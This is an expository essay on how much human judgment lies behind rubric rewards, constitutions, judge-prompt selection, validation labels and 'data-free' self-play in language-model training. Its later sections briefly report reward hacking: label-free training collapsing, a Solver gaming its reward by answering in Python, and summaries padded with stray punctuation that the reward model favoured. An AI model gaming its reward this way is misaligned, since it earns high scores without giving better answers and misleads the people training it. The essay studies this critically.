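Developers no longer typically apply the same sixteen principles to every conversation. A rubric is a set of separate criteria for scoring a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, which applies to every prompt, from a rubric, which applies to a particular prompt or subject. According to Lambert, rubrics became a common source of rewards from late 2024, as developers sought to extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer. He notes that developers usually start with a general rubric for a subject and have a model write the detailed one for each prompt.

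Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard calculation. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Models wrote the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, and marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response that meets two essential criteria and an optional one but misses an important one therefore scores 2.3 out of 3.0, or 0.77. Those four numbers influence every reward. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when they dropped them and let the judge model weigh the criteria itself, which moves the judgment somewhere harder to inspect.

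They could also compare rubrics by models with rubrics by doctors, thanks to HealthBench, a test of 5,000 conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a literature survey from 2025, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, who created the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested them on another 1,000:

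| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues emphasize that rubrics based on a reference answer work better, and conclude that expert guidance is crucial, but the table supports a more moderate conclusion. Rubrics written without a reference answer provided 8.1 of the 12 points gained over using no rubric. The other 3.9 points depended on a good reference answer, which for HealthBench meant relying on medical professionals. Models matched the physicians at writing rubrics only when given such an answer, and the physicians' own rubrics still determined every score in the table.

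A short list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics tailored to each prompt. General principles have nonetheless succeeded in Constitutional AI, and *C3AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which a few general principles produced a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones gave finer control. The results may differ because harmlessness is easier to describe in general terms than a good answer about chest pain is.

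Some developers still have people write rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method in which experts write the individual criteria for judging how well a model follows complex instructions, and reports that it worked for models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters.

The most explicit recent claim about saving expert effort comes from the investment company Vanguard. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reword users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded roughly 100 reworded questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a judge model applied throughout training. The resulting rewards improved two measures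 of search quality by up to 6 and 6.7 per cent compared with simpler yes-or-no rewards.

Bansal and colleagues describe the experts' contribution as a "small, fixed investment", which seems accurate. But the method also needs a known answer for every training question, because under their formula the rubric supplies only part of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the retrieved passages contain that answer. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the method doesn't need a correct answer for each question. They trained on about 79,000 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset that includes the answers. The 100 graded examples were thus a small addition to a large body of earlier human work, much as Constitutional AI's principles were.

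The researchers made many smaller judgments too. They took a quarter of a point off one component of the score if a reworded question exceeded 240 characters, and half a point if it opened with chatty remarks. Before training, they checked the judge model's scores against the experts' grades, which is more than many projects do. But they used the same 100 or so examples they had drawn the criteria from, so the check couldn't show how well the rubric works on cases the experts hadn't discussed.

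Shan and Shao point out that the wording and layout of a rubric can change the scores a judge model gives. They also describe systems that write and revise their own rubrics during training, which they present as self-improvement "without external supervision". These systems save people from writing rubrics, but Shan and Shao warn that the criteria may drift and that the rubric and the model may reinforce each other's mistakes. Somebody would have to read the rubrics to notice these problems.

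### What a long constitution leaves open

Published constitutions have also grown. By Sun and colleagues' count, Anthropic was using at least 58 rules for its assistant Claude in 2023. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) broke the 2026 version of Claude's constitution into 329 separate behaviours that a judge model could score, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback.

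Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote the first draft of these items. The researchers then checked them over several passes for missing behaviours, overlaps, ambiguous scales and items that a judge model couldn't score from the information it had. For example, they scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, so that a higher score always means more of one thing. They used 89 of the items in their experiments and left out the rest, mostly because those described behaviour that rarely came up.

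A list of behaviours can serve as a reward only once each behaviour has a weight. Gaebler and colleagues had models rank responses using the constitution as a guide, and calculated the weights that best reproduced the rankings. Then they changed some of the weights by hand and trained new models. Putting more weight on conservative arguments and less on liberal ones made models more conservative, even on political topics absent from the training data. Putting more weight on fulfilling requests made models more helpful but also more harmful. The new models' behaviour varied about as much as that of existing models from different developers, and in some cases more.

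The most extreme of these models would presumably violate the constitution they came from, but many weightings between the extremes are compatible with the same text. Gaebler and colleagues observe that even detailed instructions leave considerable latitude in how to balance competing considerations. A developer who publishes a constitution has therefore disclosed only part of the specification, because the rest is in the weights or whatever process takes their place.

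Gaebler and colleagues start with the constitution and don't discuss how much work went into writing it. The number of items is a poor guide to that work, since a committee might argue for months over a short document.

### Turning public statements into principles

The fullest record of how people made a constitution comes from an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants were representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

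The researchers made choices at every stage:

- **Starting examples.** They wrote 21 statements to show participants what a suitable one looks like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Without examples, people in the pilot studies had been confused and had wandered off the subject.
- **Moderation.** They removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. They also removed some clear requests, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution can't give a model the means to do so.
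- **Selection.** They grouped participants by voting pattern, which gave two groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
- **Cut-off.** They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too.
- **Merging and rewording.** Three people separately combined similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. They then rewrote each result as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

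Multiplying the shares gives minorities some protection, because a statement that an entire group rejects scores zero. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that this process still involves a kind of majority rule.

The resulting cut-off score was 0.723. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scores 0.72, so it would have just missed. Huang and colleagues admit that there was no true reference point. They matched the length of Anthropic's constitution to make the two constitutions comparable, and because their training method was more likely to work on a document of similar size. In effect, that length determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

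Merging similar principles affects how much influence each idea has, because training draws principles at random and an idea that appears in several of them is drawn more often. Anthropic's constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues merged the public's repetitions so as not to favour an idea merely because several people had submitted it separately. One could argue that an idea many people thought of independently deserves the extra weight. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording all introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", choices that other researchers might reasonably have made differently.

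Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which shared about half their ideas, and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and crowdworkers saw little difference between them in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so they could only note that some of the differences in behaviour matched differences in the texts.

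A small group of developers chose the principles for one model, while a thousand people cast 38,252 votes on the principles for the other. The two models otherwise used identical human data, and neither used human harmlessness labels in training, so a count of labels would show the same human input for both.

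## Judgment in choosing prompts, thresholds and checkpoints

Developers usually write several prompts for a judge model, compare the model's choices under each prompt with choices that people have made, and keep the prompt that produces the most agreement. These human labels are selection labels, which developers use to choose a prompt, a threshold, a checkpoint or a whole method, but which no model trains on. Machine learning researchers usually call a collection of such labels a validation set or development set.

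Papers often leave selection labels out of their totals because the model never learned from them. But choosing with labels is itself a form of learning. Suppose a researcher has K candidate prompts and D pairs of responses that people have labelled. For each prompt k, the researcher calculates

A(k) = (pairs on which the judge model, using prompt k, agrees with the human label) / D

and keeps the prompt with the highest A(k). Someone who trains a reward model does the same thing on a larger scale, searching billions of internal numbers for the settings that best fit the labels. In both cases the labels determine which system comes out, and different labels could have produced a different one.

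Picking one prompt out of eleven supplies at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information, but picking well can take many labels. The standard error of A(k), roughly the size of a typical chance error, is √(A(1 − A)/D). If the true agreement is 77 per cent, the standard error is 6.7 points with 40 labels and 0.7 points with 3,500. A researcher with 40 labels is therefore unlikely to distinguish two prompts that differ by 2 points, even after testing both on the same pairs. Because selection uses labels inefficiently, several researchers have asked what happens when the same labels are used for training instead.

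### Counting validation labels

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, proposed that a method tuned on a validation set should be compared with one trained on the training and validation data together. If a method trains on 32 examples and its developers chose the prompt with another 5,000, it should be compared with a model trained on all 5,032. They were writing about few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples. Many researchers had reported that language models were good at it, but they had often used large validation sets to choose the prompts and settings.

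Their most striking case is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Its developers reported high accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, without training on ImageNet's examples. Perez and colleagues found in the published code that the developers had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts raised accuracy by 5 per cent.

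Perez and colleagues tested how much such labels help by removing them. They had nine language models, from 82 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, complete factual statements, such as where Dante was born. The statements covered 41 kinds of fact, with about 12 candidate prompts for each. For each kind, the researchers used only five examples, both for the model to learn from and for choosing the prompt. One selection method was cross-validation, which shows the model four examples, measures how much probability it gives to the right answer on the fifth, and repeats until each example has been held out once. They also tried a method that predicts each example from the ones before it.

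Prompts chosen in these ways scored an average of 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a random pick. For most of the smaller models, the chosen prompt beat an average prompt only about 56 per cent of the time. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help.

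The gap is probably a slight overestimate. Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt using the same test questions they scored it on, about 120 for each kind of fact, so part of its lead would be luck. But they found a similar pattern on three other language tasks and when choosing training settings. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, averaged 77.3 on eight language tasks. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings using only the 32 training examples, the score fell to about 73, below two older methods it had overtaken. They used the older methods' published scores, which they doubt were free of selection either. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings for ADAPET would take several thousand examples.

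Le Scao and Rush found that a prompt can be worth hundreds of labelled examples, but Perez and colleagues argue that prompts are so effective partly because people often tune them on many examples. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered and counting every example used to decide anything about the method. They also treat trying prompts and judging the results by eye as human supervision, which would cover the researcher who reads 1,000 outputs and records no labels.

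Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that researchers can avoid choosing among prompts. They wrote 23 prompts for each of three tasks, trained a separate model with each prompt, had all the models label 1,000 unlabelled texts, and trained a final model on the combined labels. The final model did better than the best single prompt. Four prompts worked nearly as well as 23, and adding nonsense prompts made little difference, even when they outnumbered the sensible ones. On a set of 11 real-world tasks without validation labels, their method came close to non-expert humans on seven.

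People still had to write the prompts, and Schick and Schütze had used labeled datasets to work out how best to use them. But their result shows that a good outcome needn't depend on finding the one best prompt. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues similarly drew a principle at random for each label, and found that this gave a more robust preference model than using one principle throughout.

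### Training on the validation labels instead

The same problem arose in weak supervision, which trains a model on labels from inexpensive, unreliable sources. To sort film reviews, for instance, a researcher might write a few dozen rules, such as one that marks any review containing "awful" as negative, and run them over the whole collection. The researcher then uses elaborate training methods to try to produce a model that is more accurate than the rules. AI feedback similarly replaces careful labels with plentiful ones.

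Zhu, Shen and colleagues (*Weaker Than You Think*, 2023) noticed that weak supervision methods trained on weak labels but relied on validation sets with correct labels, made by people, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The validation sets in the eight datasets they examined had between 178 and 12,000 examples. When they trained a model on the validation set alone, it beat all the weak supervision methods in almost every case.

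They then chose settings with weak labels instead of correct ones. The methods barely improved on the rules' labels, and did no better than with settings picked at random. So the methods depended on having correct labels for choosing settings, even though they never trained on them.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of correct labels. With fewer than five per category, weak supervision worked better than training directly on the correct labels. With about 10 per category, direct training often matched one of the best weak supervision methods, although the task of marking names in text took 400 labelled sentences. Using both kinds of label helped, but it also removed most of the differences between methods. The simplest method, followed by further training on the correct labels, did as well as the sophisticated ones or better. With 50 correct labels per category, adding weak supervision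 gained less than 1 per cent on six of the eight datasets.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets were too easy. They measured the crossover point, the number of correct labels at which direct training catches up. They confirmed the earlier result on the older datasets, with a crossover below 200 labels on four of six. The crossover came after more than 1,000 labels on two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories and Amazon reviews into 31. On another, spotting unfair clauses in terms of service, direct training still trailed after using all 200 available labels. It scored 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58 for weak supervision followed by training on the same labels.

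The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Zhu and colleagues mostly count labels per category and Zhang and colleagues count the total. A thousand labels spread over 77 categories is about 13 each, close to the earlier figure of 10. In the unfair-clauses data, more than 90 per cent of the sentences belong to a single one of the nine categories, so 200 labels probably include fewer than 20 from the other eight combined. The Amazon reviews, at more than 32 labels per category, are a clearer exception.

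Weak supervision in the reply also used more human judgment than its weak labels suggest. Zhang and colleagues still used the validation labels to decide when to stop training. Before writing the rules, they read labelled examples, 250 for the Amazon reviews and 24 for the unfair clauses. A law graduate student wrote the rules for the clauses. For a dataset about chemicals and proteins, they revised the existing rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. This moved the crossover from about 800 labels to about 1,600 by one of their two measures, while the improvement by the other was smaller. A count of labels would leave out the advice and the rewriting, even though they were worth about 800 labels by the first measure.

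### Choosing a prompt for the AI judge

Lee and colleagues chose the judge model's prompts by comparing eleven for summarization and ten each for helpful and harmless dialogue. Some prompts only asked which response was better, while others defined a good response at length. Some included up to eight worked examples, and some had the judge model write out its reasoning before answering.

The researchers scored each prompt by how often the judge model agreed with human raters on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of responses per task. The pairs came from the same public datasets they used to train the RLHF reward models. For summarization, they kept only pairs where the human rater was highly confident, which presumably made agreement easier to reach and less noisy to measure.

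| Task | Agreement with the plainest prompt | Agreement with the best prompt | What the best prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 76.1% | 78.0% | detailed instructions and reasoning |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 69.1% | reasoning |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.4% | 72.1% | two worked examples |

A researcher would have struggled to guess which prompts would work best. The type of prompt that was best for summarization did no better than the plainest one on helpful dialogue, and adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions for summarization cut agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent. Differences of 2 or 3 points also take thousands of labels to measure reliably. Lee and colleagues used between 9,000 and 12,000 selection labels across the three tasks. They didn't have to pay for these because the datasets already existed, but a developer with a new task would have to collect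 some or do without.

These labels do not undermine the finding that RLAIF matches RLHF, because the comparison favoured RLHF. Under Perez and colleagues' rule, a fair comparison would give RLHF the same 3,000 to 4,000 human labels. Lee and colleagues gave it far more, training it on the whole training portion of each dataset. The summarization dataset alone has 92,000 comparisons.

A test of the small set of labels on its own is missing. If a reward model trained on 3,500 human labels did as well as one trained on AI labels, the AI labels would have added nothing. Zhu and colleagues' results are a reason to run that test, but not to expect a particular outcome. Preferences between summaries are probably harder to learn than the categories in their datasets, and 3,500 labels may not be enough. Lee and colleagues did try adding AI labels to the full set of human labels for summarization, and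 saw no improvement over human labels alone.

They also measured how much the choice of prompt affected the final summaries. They trained one summarization model with labels from the plainest prompt and another with labels from the best one, kept everything else the same, and asked people to compare the models' summaries. They then estimated what the preferences would have been at equal length, since people may favour longer summaries.

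| Comparison | Preferred | Preferred, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt over plainest prompt | 59% | 55% |
| Plainest prompt over fine-tuned baseline | 63% | 59% |
| Best prompt over fine-tuned baseline | 67% | 63% |

The choice among eleven prompts raised agreement by 1.9 points, and that gain produced a model that people preferred 59 per cent of the time.

But most of the benefit of AI feedback didn't depend on this choice. The best prompt's win rate against the baseline was 17 points above an even split of 50 per cent, and the plainest prompt's was 13 points above. After adjusting for length, the leads were 13 and 9 points. A developer who had never looked at a selection label would have ended up with a somewhat worse model that still clearly beat the baseline.

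Even the 4-point difference is uncertain. RLAIF with the same best prompt beat the fine-tuned baseline 71 per cent of the time in the main experiment but 67 per cent in this one, so results can vary between experiments by as much as the prompt seems to add. The head-to-head figure of 59 per cent is statistically significant, but Lee and colleagues point out that they compared only two models.

Lee and colleagues found that the reward model trained on the plainest prompt's labels agreed with held-out human preferences 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.2 per cent for the one trained on the best prompt's labels. If they had selected the prompt by this measure, they would have picked the one whose final model people liked less. They conclude that the way to assess a reward model is to finish the training and have people evaluate the result. They are probably right, but this is also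 the most expensive way to choose a prompt.

### Choosing when to stop

The last checkpoint from reinforcement learning is often not the best. Bai and colleagues' models, for example, became harsh and formulaic when trained for too long. To choose each final model, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints that scored well with the reward model, had a language model compare each one's responses with the baseline's, and read a dozen examples themselves. They then chose one checkpoint by weighing the language model's comparisons against their own impressions.

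Reading a dozen examples can show that a model has started to repeat itself, though it can't measure quality to within a few points. Reading evidently helped in this project, where the researchers noticed that both RLHF and RLAIF summaries often ended in stray full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward model scored them highly. They wrote a program to strip certain symbols from the ends of the summaries before anyone evaluated them.

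They also used held-out human preferences to compare two starting points for the summarization reward models, and chose the more accurate one for each type. Starting from the fine-tuned model raised the AI-feedback reward model's accuracy from 73.0 to 74.2 per cent but slightly lowered the human-feedback model's accuracy.

None of this seems to favour RLAIF over RLHF, because both received the same treatment. It might have widened their lead over the summarization baseline a little, since the researchers trained that model for a single pass through the data and describe no similar choice of checkpoint. They also dropped a fourth dataset after finding that neither method improved meaningfully on the baseline after adjusting for length. Dropping it makes AI feedback look more widely useful than it was in their trials, though it doesn't favour either method.

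Stopping at the right time matters even more for methods that train without labels. In one such method, the model answers a question many times and training rewards the most common answer, on the assumption that the majority is usually right. When the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites several studies in which training without labels eventually led to collapse or reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without giving better answers. If a researcher picks the best checkpoint from such a run by scoring checkpoints on questions with known answers, the method has used labels for selection, even though it used none for training.

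### Limiting the judge's confidence

Developers also choose thresholds, often with less evidence than they have for prompts. In one version of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had the judge model reason step by step before choosing between two responses. Because the model usually stated in its reasoning which response was better, it then gave that response a probability close to 100 per cent. An assistant trained on these probabilities gave more extreme responses.

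To prevent this, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. With a range of 20 to 80 per cent, a label of 99 per cent becomes 80. That range helped slightly, but a range of 40 to 60 per cent helped more, and they used it for their main results.

The formula for reward models shows how large a change this is. If σ(r(A) − r(B)) has to equal the label, then the gap between the two scores has to equal log(p/(1 − p)), using natural logarithms:

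| Label for the preferred response | Gap in scores that fits the label |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 |

The clamp preserves which response the judge model rated better but discards nearly all of the model's confidence in that rating. A response that is slightly less harmful than its alternative and one that is vastly less harmful can both be labelled 60 per cent. Whether this is desirable depends on values as well as engineering, because the clamp affects how strongly training pushes the assistant away from the worst responses.

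Bai and colleagues list clamping among several strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to produce more varied and better responses, so the choice rested at least partly on someone's reading of the outputs. They settled on the narrowest range they mention trying. Labels of 50 per cent would favour neither response, so narrowing the range must stop helping somewhere between 60 and 50, but 45 to 55 might have worked better still.

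The paper's conclusions depend less on the clamp than this may suggest. Bai and colleagues also trained a version without written reasoning, which needed no clamp because the judge model's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated. Answers to which it assigned a 70 per cent probability were right about 70 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers found this version slightly more helpful and slightly less harmless than the clamped one, and both were more harmless than the assistants trained with RLHF.

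### Choosing which items people label

Developers can also use a model to decide where human labels would be most useful. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method from Microsoft whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. They report that it matches full human annotation with only 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels. It works in rounds:

1. A language model labels every pair of responses.
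2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels. For each pair, they subtract the score of the rejected response from the score of the preferred one.
3. They sort the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the reward model agrees with the label. A negative one means that the label conflicts with the general pattern and is more likely to be wrong.
4. They reverse the labels with the most negative differences automatically, and send the next batch of doubtful pairs to people.
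5. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable, then return to the sorting step.

Xu and colleagues tested this on the summarization dataset that Lee and colleagues used and on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o's labels alone agreed with people's labels 74.7 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 89.6 per cent after people labelled about 9,700 of the 161,000 pairs (6 per cent). For summarization, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent after people labelled 7 per cent of the pairs. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less, which is good evidence that the targeting works.

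By default, the researchers repeated the human labels four times each in the training data so that the AI labels wouldn't swamp them. They also left out a share of the AI labels nearest the doubtful region, which fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent in later rounds. They write that they chose these values by "heuristics and limited empirical observations" and that better ones may exist.

The settings clearly affect the results. In a test that started with labels from a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, agreement on Anthropic's data reached 87.7 per cent after five rounds. When the researchers neither repeated human labels nor left out doubtful ones, it reached only 75.8 per cent, barely above the starting 75.0, even though people had labelled just as many pairs. This comparison switched both features off entirely, so it doesn't show that their exact values matter this much.

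Two further choices depended on labels outside the 6 to 7 per cent. Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of the data, after trying the full set, a half, a quarter and an eighth, and they stopped after six or seven rounds. They judged the quarter and the stopping points optimal by measuring accuracy on test data, which they could do only because people had already labelled it. A company starting with unlabelled data would have to pay for its own test set or stop when its budget ran out.

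The larger problem is that the 9,700 human answers came from a dataset the researchers had already corrected using the full set of 161,000 labels. Whenever the method required a human label, they looked it up in the existing dataset rather than collecting a new one, which is a normal way to test such methods. But they had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25 per cent of Anthropic's data and 20 per cent of the summarization data. The 9,700 answers were therefore cleaner than the crowdworkers' own.

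Xu and colleagues have reasons for doing this. Both datasets are known to contain many mistakes, and because the method selects pairs that look mislabelled, it would also collect a disproportionate number of bad human labels. They also found that models trained on the corrected labels did better than models trained on the originals, and they expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label. If a company's own specialists are that careful, the saving may be about as large as Xu and colleagues report. With ordinary crowdworkers' labels it would probably be smaller, but the paper's main experiments don't show by how much.

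*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies a similar idea to training by majority vote, using a limited number of correct answers to prevent collapse. In one set of comparisons, every strategy for choosing which questions to label could pick only from questions the majority got wrong. That is a fair way to compare strategies, but a developer can't identify those questions without already knowing the right answers.

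## Judgment inherited from earlier training or bought from contractors

Lee and colleagues paid nothing for their selection labels because other people had already made them. Most pipelines use far more inherited judgment, meaning human judgment already built into the models and datasets they rely on. The researchers didn't supply this judgment and often can't inspect it, so they rarely include it in their totals.

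### How a pipeline inherits judgment

A pipeline inherits human judgment most directly when it starts from a model that has already learned from human instructions or preferences. In Constitutional AI, an RLHF assistant wrote the first responses, then criticized and revised them. Bai and colleagues had trained it on human comparisons of helpfulness only, so this doesn't undermine their narrow claim about harmfulness labels. But the assistant's tendency to follow instructions, including instructions to criticize its own responses, came partly from crowdworkers' judgments.

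The judge model in Lee and colleagues' study inherited less human judgment from earlier training. It was a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had been through instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, but not through reinforcement learning. To test how much a strong judge matters, Lee and colleagues replaced the large PaLM 2 with a judge no bigger than the model in training, and the summaries' win rate against the baseline fell only from 71 to 68 per cent. For helpful dialogue, they used the same checkpoint as the judge and as the starting point for training, and evaluators preferred the trained model to that starting point 66 per cent of the time. Both models had the same instruction tuning, so better earlier training can't explain the gain.

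A pipeline can also inherit judgment through distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on another model's outputs. Alpaca was trained this way, as was the chatbot Vicuna, which learned from conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared. Sun and colleagues write that such models "indirectly inherit the dependence" on intensive human supervision. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, that stronger models now write better training responses than most people can at scale, and that developers of open models commonly take these responses from closed models.

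The third route is human-written seed data, which a model expands into a much larger set. Alpaca and Self-Align, for example, both use seed instructions from Self-Instruct.

Data that a company buys as human work can also come from models. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, quotes a Wall Street Journal story about 27,000 question-and-answer pairs that Meta ordered from the data company Scale AI. Meta's researchers noticed that many answers sounded alike or began "as an AI language model", because the contractors had used ChatGPT. Dai asks how anyone would catch a contractor who let a model choose between two responses. A preference label has no telltale wording, so some of the labels in RLHF datasets may well be AI feedback that companies paid for as human feedback.

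### Who should be charged for an old label?

Suppose two laboratories run the same pipeline with the same judge model and end up with identical assistants. One laboratory trained the judge on 100,000 human labels, and the other rents it. Each also collects 500 selection labels. How many human labels did each assistant take?

One could charge each laboratory for all the past work, for a share of it, or only for what the laboratory itself added:

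| Rule | Laboratory that trained the judge | Laboratory that rents it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge | 100,500 | 100,500 | What human work does this result depend on? |
| Equal shares | 50,500 | 50,500 | How much human work is there per assistant, across everyone who uses the judge? |
| Added work only | 100,500 | 500 | How much more work would someone need who already has access to the judge? |

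Counting inherited labels in full gives identical assistants the same total, which seems right if the question is whether a method can do without human judgment. Researchers in scalable oversight need this total because if people can't give good labels on some future task, a method that relies on a judge trained with such labels won't work there, whoever paid for them. The drawback is that some labels are counted twice, so the two laboratories together report 201,000 labels when people made only 101,000.

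Dividing the old labels among the laboratories that use the judge gives the right total, but it makes each laboratory's figure depend on how many others use it. If 98 more laboratories rent the judge, each one's share falls from 50,000 labels to 1,000, even if its assistant hasn't changed. No one can know when a paper comes out how many laboratories will eventually use the judge.

Counting only added work suits a company planning its budget, and it is how most people treat tools. They don't include the hours spent writing an operating system in the work of making a spreadsheet. However, the figure depends on where a project begins. If the laboratory that trained its own judge published the judge in January and the pipeline in June, the June paper would need to report only 500 labels.

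A full count of inherited human judgment also needs a limit, or it would include everyone who wrote the text a model was pretrained on. A sensible limit is to count only the work people did to tell a model which responses are better, since AI feedback is meant to replace that work. Even this work can be hard to trace, as a recent example shows.

### A "data-free" method under the three rules

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta in which one model plays two roles, Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes instructions, and the Solver answers each one several times. A reward model scores the answers. The Solver earns credit for answers that score above the average for that instruction. The Challenger earns more when the average is low, so the Challenger learns to write instructions that the Solver handles badly. According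 to the abstract, models improve "without additional data".

The starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions with the starting model's. The starting model would win a third of the time against itself, with the rest split between ties and losses. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6 per cent, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on the Alpaca dataset's prompts, which raised it to 40.9 per cent. Self-play after that reinforcement learning raised it to 43.1 per cent.

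All these methods used the same reward model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the family that also supplied the starting Judge in J-Zero. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that they gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on the 26 million that passed checking. In the first stage, which ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs, human annotators verified some of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. The annotators remained responsible for the final decision.

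In that stage, the human-verified pairs were used mostly to choose the best checkpoint, to find the kinds of pairs the reward model got wrong, and to provide worked examples for the language models that labelled the rest. Counting only the labels used for training would miss most of this work. In a test on one round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 point, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. (Liu and colleagues suggest that weak judge models may be part of the reason.) Human labels also helped more when annotators worked carefully. Annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses added 0.4 point, compared with 3.2 for those who followed the full protocol.

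If all inherited human judgment is counted, "data-free" is badly wrong. Self-play depends on the Skywork annotators, the people behind the public preference datasets, and whoever helped to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reward model is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so adding up labels along every branch would count that last group's work more than once.

Kuba and colleagues provide some evidence that the inherited judgment matters. During development they mostly used a different reward model, from the OpenAssistant project. Training raised the scores it gave, but the gains didn't carry over to AlpacaEval for any method they tried. In some runs the Solver learned to earn high rewards by answering most questions in Python. Skywork-Reward-V2, in contrast, "turned out to be very reliable". The two reward models differ in more than the human work behind them, so the comparison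 doesn't isolate the effect of that work, but the method clearly doesn't work with every reward model. Kuba and colleagues accept that, where no checkable answer exists, the reward model's judgment limits how good the result can be.

An equal share would be small and impossible to state, since anybody can download Skywork-Reward-V2.

The claim is nearly right if it counts only the human work that the method added. The researchers wrote a prompt for the Challenger and a scoring prompt with seven criteria. They included the scoring prompt because play sometimes degenerated into nonsense without it. The two prompts total a few hundred words, but they visibly affected the results. One criterion awards a point for an instruction that is "clear, specific, and well-structured". The trained models got worse on Koala, a part of AlpacaEval with questions from typical chatbot users, and Kuba and colleagues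 think this is because their method favours a structured, orderly style.

The experiment mainly shows that a model can write training prompts for itself that are about as good as those in the Alpaca dataset. This helps anyone who has a good reward model but no prompts. It saves very little human work, however, because a model also wrote Alpaca's prompts, starting from the 175 seed instructions.

Other papers with "zero" in their titles leave out different things:

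| Work | What training does without | Starting point | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | tasks written by people | existing language model | running code |
| Language Self-Play | a set of training prompts | instruction-tuned model | reward model and scoring prompt |
| *Dr. Zero* (2026) | questions and answers written by people | existing language model | a search environment |
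| *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) | all natural text | random numbers | predicting the output of generated programs |

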